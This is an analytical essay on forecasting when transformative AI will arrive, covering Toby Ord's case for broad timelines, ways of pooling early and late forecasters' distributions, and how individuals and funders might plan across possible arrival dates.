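In a March 2026 Forethought essay, Toby Ord argues that anyone making plans around AI should have *broad timelines*, a distribution that gives real weight to both early and late arrival. He forecasts the arrival of *transformative AI*, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the pace of science and technology. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from about 2029 to 2126 (3 to 100 years away).

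Ord argues for wide distributions partly because the people who disagree about dates are intelligent, well informed and familiar with different fields. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to think it very unlikely that any of them understands the matter better, although among equals that happens half the time. He also points out that leading forecasters already have wide distributions. Even Kokotajlo, known for early dates, had an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 when Ord wrote. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each gave a distribution for when AI could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the three curves had the same right-skewed shape and overlapped a good deal. Ord thinks averaging them would be a reasonable choice.

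This is better evidence about people who publish distributions than about the two camps as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor publish no dates, so Erdil has to represent the late side. Kokotajlo's dates have also moved much earlier since March, so his current distribution is probably narrower than the one Ord described. It still leaves a large chance of later arrival.

Some of the distribution's width may come from the threshold for transformative AI. Ord's essay gives several signs that AI has reached it, including that AI has made half of all people permanently unemployable. Readers objected that these signs could appear years apart. Ord replied that he wants to estimate the deadline for useful work, such as solving alignment, and that no checkable definition matches that deadline. For example, a forecaster who sets the threshold at automation of 99% of remote jobs has to guess how hard the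 last few are to automate, which hardly matters for the deadline.

### Different parts of one distribution

Ord thinks a substantial part of the disagreement comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. He divided Kokotajlo's by American presidential term:

| When AI matches top human experts | Probability |
|---|---|
| Current term (to January 2029) | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
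| The term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Arrival under the current president is unlikely, but the chance is still more than one in four, so people who think the alarm is excessive and people who want the government to act now can both truthfully cite the same forecast. The next term is the most likely, but a plan that assumed arrival then would leave out 65% of the probability.

Ord's own forecast can be described in the same two ways. He gives about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years and a 50% chance that it comes after 2038. People worried about early arrival talk about it because so much would be at stake, even if they think it unlikely, while more cautious people talk about the years they think most probable.

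Two people can check whether they disagree by each giving the chance that the same threshold will be reached by each of a few dates. Sometimes they will find that they do disagree. Amodei said in February 2025 that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses would almost certainly arrive by 2030, while Erdil's median is 2045. No single distribution fits both views unless they refer to thresholds that would be reached many years apart.

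Ord also thinks that giving a single year communicates badly, because most people treat it as the date after which they can complain. In Wiblin's August 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he said that the best short answer to when AI will arrive is "we don't know". He was more specific when a reader asked what to tell friends, and suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. This gives a rough probability for each of two dates, and most people can follow it without a graph.

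### Combining two camps

Ord's proposal leaves open how to turn several people's forecasts into one. The two common methods can give quite different results. Suppose an early camp and a late camp forecast the same threshold from the start of 2027. A *linear pool*, or mixture, is the weighted average of their probabilities. If w is the weight on the early camp,

pooled probability = w × early camp's probability + (1 − w) × late camp's probability.

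A *logarithmic pool* multiplies the probabilities instead, after raising each to the power of its weight:

pooled probability ∝ (early camp's probability)^w × (late camp's probability)^(1 − w).

The results are then rescaled to add up to 100%. The table gives both camps equal weight and adds a third forecaster, who expects arrival in the middle years.

| Arrival | Early camp | Late camp | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Middle forecaster |
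|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 70% | 5% | 37.5% | 28% | 15% |
| 2032–2041 | 20% | 25% | 22.5% | 33% | 60% |
| 2042 or later, or never | 10% | 70% | 40% | 39% | 25% |

If probability is spread evenly within each period, the linear pool's median is in mid-2037, the middle forecaster's is in late 2037 and the logarithmic pool's is in late 2038. These medians are close even though the forecasts differ widely. The middle forecaster gives a 60% chance of arrival in 2032–2041, while the linear pool gives 22.5%, less than it gives either of the other periods. The linear pool's median still falls in 2032–2041 because about as much of its probability lies before those years as after them.

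An intermediate estimate expresses a belief about the middle years only if it comes with a high probability for those years and a reason for that probability. The linear pool's estimate of 2037 has neither; it summarizes doubt about which camp is right. Planning for 2037 in particular would not match what either camp expects.

The choice of periods exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the first period is only five years long and the last has no end. If the 40% for late arrival is spread evenly over 2042–2081, each of those years gets 1%, compared with 2.25% for each middle year and 7.5% for each early one. The pooled curve then has no dip in the middle, though less than a quarter of the probability still falls in the decade that contains the median.

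The logarithmic pool gives the middle years 33%, more than either camp does. Because the pool multiplies the camps' probabilities, a period gets a low result if either camp thinks it very unlikely, and only the middle years avoid this. The result makes sense if each camp has good evidence against the other's favoured period, for example if the early camp has shown that the technology can't take thirty years and the late camp has shown that it can't arrive within three. If one camp is mistaken, though, its objection is not useful evidence, and the extra probability for the middle years comes only from the formula.

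Multiplication also lets one camp rule out a period by giving it 0%, and the result depends on how finely the forecaster divides time. If the forecaster merges the two later periods before pooling, the chance of arrival by the end of 2031 falls from 28% to 26%, while the linear pool gives 37.5% either way.

### How the pool should change

If the linear pool represents doubt about which camp is right, new evidence should change the camps' weights. Each camp's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability it gave to what happened.

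Suppose each camp starts with a weight of 50% and the technology hasn't arrived by the end of 2031. The early camp gave this a 30% chance and the late camp 95%, so the early camp's weight falls to 30/(30 + 95), or 24%. Now suppose instead that, starting from equal weights, we check an early milestone that the early camp thought 80% likely and the late camp 20%. The early camp's weight rises to 80% if the milestone is reached and falls to 20% if it is missed.

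| Evidence | Weight of early camp | 2027–2031 | 2032–2041 | 2042 or later, or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 37.5% | 22.5% | 40% |
| Milestone reached | 80% | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Milestone missed | 20% | 18% | 24% | 58% |
| No arrival by the end of 2031 | 24% | – | 36% | 64% |

For simplicity, the milestone rows assume that reaching or missing the milestone changes the weight given to each camp but not either camp's forecast. The chance of arrival in the middle years stays between 21% and 24% either way, because the two camps give those years similar chances. The result mainly shifts probability between the early and late periods.

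The median, by contrast, moves from mid-2037 to spring 2031 if the milestone is reached, and past 2041 if it is missed. One way to tell whether someone actually believes in 2037 is therefore to ask how they would react to a result that one camp expected and the other didn't. If either outcome would move their date out of the 2030s, their 2037 was an average of the two camps' dates.

Such milestones are hard to find, as the two camps discovered at their 2025 workshop. Reaching a milestone that the early camp thinks 55% likely and the other camp thinks 45% likely would raise the early camp's weight only from 50% to 55%.

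After five years without arrival, the logarithmic pool gives a 46% chance of arrival in 2032–2041, compared with the linear pool's 36%. The logarithmic pool removes the years that have passed and rescales the rest, but it doesn't reduce the early camp's weight for its failed forecast. A forecaster who wants to learn which camp to trust therefore has a good reason to use the linear pool and keep track of the weights.

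### How much weight each camp deserves

Giving the camps equal weight treats them as *epistemic peers*, people who are about equally well informed and equally good at reasoning about the question. The philosopher David Christensen gives the example of two friends who each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. If they are usually equally reliable, each should become less confident on hearing the other's answer. Thomas Kelly objects that the evidence itself still counts. If one friend calculated correctly, the figures on the bill support that answer, and the other's mistake doesn't change that.

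Kelly's objection is hard to apply to AI dates, even if it is right, because nobody can yet check the answer the way the friends can recheck the sum on a restaurant bill. Forecasters' track records on related questions are a partial substitute, and they can justify giving forecasts unequal weights if those questions test the same judgement.

A more practical objection is that deferring to peers can count the same evidence several times. If four forecasters have early dates because they all read the same METR report, and a fifth has a late date because of data on adoption, the five opinions rest on only two pieces of evidence. Giving each person an equal vote puts 80% of the weight on the early camp, which raises the chance of arrival by the end of 2031 to 57%, using the table above. Giving each piece of evidence equal weight leaves the chance at 37.5%. AI forecasting has this problem because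 people such as Kokotajlo and Lifland influence each other's dates and rely on the same METR reports.

Forecasters can also defer to views that already reflect deference. Suppose Ana's own view is a 60% chance of arrival by some date, and Ben's is 20%. Ana moves halfway to Ben and announces 40%. Ben, who takes this to be Ana's independent view, moves halfway to her and announces 30%. Ben has more influence only because Ana deferred first, and if they keep moving halfway to each other, they end up at 33% instead of the 40% they would have reached by averaging their original views.

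The same mistake can make a distribution too wide. If each forecaster has already widened their distribution to allow for the others' views, mixing the distributions counts the disagreement twice. Some of Kokotajlo's long tail may have come from taking sceptics seriously. If so, averaging his forecast with a sceptic's gives the sceptic's view extra weight.

Forecasters could avoid much of this by publishing two numbers, one based only on the evidence and arguments and one that also accounts for other people's opinions. One reader of Ord's essay said he usually gives something closer to the first, to avoid starting a chain of deference. Accounting for other views would make his distribution somewhat wider and his median later. The objection affects the weights more than Ord's conclusion. Correcting for shared evidence leaves fewer independent opinions, but they still disagree by decades.

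### Reasons to expect a middle date

There are reasons to expect arrival in the 2030s, though the linear pool isn't one of them. The most concrete is that the computing power used for AI may soon grow more slowly. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin says the computing power available for AI has been tripling every year, while the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. The AI industry can grow faster than chipmaking capacity for a while by taking chips and memory that would have gone into phones, games consoles and other computers. But by 2030 it is on track to use a huge fraction of the factories' output, and he expects progress to slow after that unless something new speeds it up.

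How much a slowdown delays arrival depends on how far away the threshold is. In the table, effective compute grows tenfold a year from the start of 2027, and either continues at that rate or slows to threefold a year after 2030.

| Effective compute needed, compared with the start of 2027 | Constant growth | Slowdown after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times as much | end of 2029 | end of 2029 |
| 1 million times | end of 2032 | early 2035 |
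| 100 million times | end of 2034 | spring 2039 |
| 10 billion times | end of 2036 | mid-2043 |

A slowdown doesn't affect a threshold that developers will reach before 2030, and it delays a very distant one until after the middle years. So it makes arrival in the late 2030s likely only for someone who thinks the requirement is moderately beyond what developers can afford in 2030.

Another possible cause is a delay between intelligence and useful skill. In the August interview, Ord compared a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate applying for a first job. It would still lack the experience, relationships and trust that senior work requires, and he guessed that acquiring them could take six months to 20 years, depending on the job. If such a system appeared in 2029 and needed seven years to learn most senior jobs, a large economic effect would come around 2036.

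A reason for doubting early dates can also count against middle ones. Ord also said that if scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, this may mean that AGI requires new ideas. That would lower the chance of arrival in the years just after that.

Wiblin lists four open questions that separate people who expect superintelligence around 2028 from those who think it is 15 to 25 years away:

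- how many human skills AI needs before it can improve itself without help;
- whether current methods leave out some crucial ability, such as original insight;
- how much training on checkable tasks, such as coding, improves performance on messy ones;
- whether a shortage of computing power would hold back fully automated research.

Suppose the technology arrives in 2029 if all four answers favour speed, and each unfavourable answer adds five years. If each answer has an independent 50% chance of being unfavourable, the technology has a 62.5% chance of arriving in 2034 or 2039, and about a 6% chance each of arriving in 2029 and 2049. If the answers are always either all favourable or all unfavourable, 2029 and 2049 have a 50% chance each, and the years between have none. The average date is 2039 in both cases.

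The case for a middle date therefore depends partly on how closely the causes are linked. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that each camp is more likely to be wholly wrong than slightly wrong would make sense if the answers were strongly linked. Some of Wiblin's questions seem linked, since strong transfer from coding to messy tasks would leave fewer abilities missing. But a shortage of computing power could hold back research whatever the answers to the other three questions, so some intermediate outcomes seem plausible.

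### Middle scenarios and the middle years

A scenario can also be intermediate in how much AI changes the world. *A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025), written in response to the *AI 2027* team's request for rival stories, uses "medium" to mean large effects without superintelligence. In the story, AI systems can do most office jobs by spring 2027, but about 4% of people are still smarter than the best models. Further gains in intelligence take too much computation, and automating AI research brings little benefit. By the end of 2029, a quarter of the American workforce is unemployed, humanoid robots are spreading and the economy is growing by 20% a year. Superintelligence still hasn't arrived in 2035.

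Someone who only averaged the two camps' dates would miss this possibility, because the scenario combines *AI 2027*'s early dates for many jobs with no date for superintelligence. The scenario also gives a cause that evidence can test. In it, AI research is hard to automate significantly in 2027, and METR's estimate of a 1.7x speed-up at Anthropic counts against that. The estimate doesn't refute the whole scenario, because even much faster research could run into the limit on intelligence that the scenario describes.

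The middle years may also deserve attention, even if transformative AI is unlikely to arrive in them. Baum's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020) proposes the *medium-term AI hypothesis*, that there is an intermediate period whose AI matters both to people concerned with present problems and to people concerned with human-level AI. Baum places the medium term between near-term AI, which already exists or has a clear path to being built, and long-term AI, which has at least human-level general intelligence. If the hypothesis is false, the period is a "dead zone", too uncertain for the first group to care about and too insignificant for the second.

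Baum argues that the hypothesis is more likely to hold if technologies and institutions persist from one period to the next, as many do. The United Nations Security Council still has the permanent members it had in 1945, and the US Air Force plans to fly the B-52H bomber, built in the 1960s, through the 2050s. Rules for autonomous weapons would matter to people worried about civilian deaths today and could also affect a later race to build human-level AI. Baum found some support for the hypothesis in governance, corporate behaviour and military affairs, but thought other cases were unclear. A very long medium term would make a dead zone more likely.

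The hypothesis is about importance, so it can't make a middle date more probable. In the linear pool, the chance of arrival in 2032–2041 is only 22.5%, but the chance that the world has not crossed the threshold by the start of 2032 is 62.5%. Institutions designed for that world would be useful in far more futures than a plan that works only if AI arrives in 2037.

### Planning across the dates

Ord warns officials against waiting for the uncertainty to clear. It probably won't clear until the events have begun, when only crude responses will be possible. In the interview, he extended his comparison with a volcano. A town that might face an eruption within a year needs an evacuation plan. If it might have ten years, it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, because it can't build them once the eruption begins.

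He first recommends *hedging* against early arrival, which means devoting somewhat more effort to it than its probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments, universities and charities hedge far too little. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may hedge too much, and may in effect be betting on early arrival.

The opposite error is to abandon anything that takes several years. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years from planning to having a real effect. By his estimates, there is a 20% chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. More generally, if p is the chance that AI arrives before a project pays off, and its arrival would make the project worthless, the project has to be 1/(1 − p) times as valuable to match one that pays off immediately.

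For a five-year project starting in 2027, that factor is 1.25 on Ord's 20%, 1.6 on the linear pool and 3.3 on the early camp's forecast. Someone in the early camp should therefore choose the five-year project if it would do ten times as much good. Ord thinks such differences are common, because organisations and research fields can grow for decades. He and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to give much of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for early arrival.

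The calculation can be wrong in either direction. A project may produce benefits along the way, which makes long projects better than the formula implies. But work done now may be worth more than the same work later, because fewer people are doing it now. Ord accepts that this effect is sometimes larger than the risk of finishing too late. He also warns against choosing a plan to avoid feeling foolish. A person who spends four years on a book that AI makes irrelevant will regret it, but may still have made the right choice.

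If the technology arrives later, it will also arrive under different conditions. By 2035 the United States will have a different president, other companies may lead, and China may make its own advanced chips. Ord concludes that people should be more ready to consider proposals that are politically impossible today, and less willing to give up their principles to please whoever is in power now.

Ord wants the whole community to cover the plausible dates as a *portfolio*, while individuals specialise. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, similarly suggests that employees of leading AI companies and people in key government posts concentrate on very early arrival, and school students more on later dates. As a rough guide for the whole group, he suggests the date before which arrival has a 30% chance. In the linear pool, that is the end of 2030, more than six years before the median.

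### Whether early dates deserve most of the effort

One reader agreed with Ord that the distribution should be wide but thought most people should still work on early arrival. He gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He argued that action also matters more if arrival is early, because fewer people are preparing for that case, it is riskier, and it is easier to plan for a world much like today's. Much of this work will still be useful if arrival comes later, but work aimed at later dates helps less if arrival is early.

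This argument needs an estimate of *leverage*, the good that a given effort does if arrival comes in a particular period. If each doubling of effort within a period adds the same benefit, effort is best divided in proportion to probability times leverage. With equal leverage in every period, the linear pool puts 37.5% of the effort into early arrival. If leverage is twice as high for early arrival as for either later period, that share rises to 55%. Early arrival would warrant 80% of the effort only if its leverage were nearly seven times as high.

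Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) tries to estimate how leverage differs if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. According to the note, early arrival is more neglected and carries a higher risk of AI takeover, but later arrival gives people time to gather money, train researchers and understand the problem better. The note also estimates that, if humanity avoided a takeover, the future would be 30% to 50% more valuable with arrival by 2035 than by 2027, mainly because very fast progress could concentrate power in a few hands. The estimated advantage of 2035 over 2045 is 55% to 90%, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by 2045.

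On these figures, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point if arrival comes in 2035 does as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points if arrival comes in 2027. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well achieve the larger cut. Funders have more reason to focus on 2035, because a new field can't absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. People trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover probably have the most leverage if arrival is more than ten years away.

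Forethought calls this a rough research note, and its numbers depend on contestable judgements about which governments would shape the future well. The argument that leverage differs between kinds of work is stronger than any of the percentages. It also supports Ord's portfolio over the reader's advice to most people, because the best date to focus on depends on what a person can do.

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think that dates get too much attention. In their view, the risk has for years been high and close enough to justify action, and a plan that changes with every new forecast is too fragile. One of them describes people who dropped projects that would peak in 2029 to look for faster ones, lost months, and ended up with something worse. She thinks they treat the median date as a deadline, as if work finished after it would not count.

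That is a fair criticism of planning around a median, and Ord makes much the same one. A campaign for a pause also depends little on the date, because its supporters want one whether arrival is three years away or fifteen. Other choices do depend on it, such as whether to start a five-year doctorate that would do twice as much good as the best quick alternative. The two options break even at a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2031, so the doctorate is worth starting at the linear pool's 37.5% but not at the early camp's 70%. A student needs to know only whether the chance is above or below 50%.
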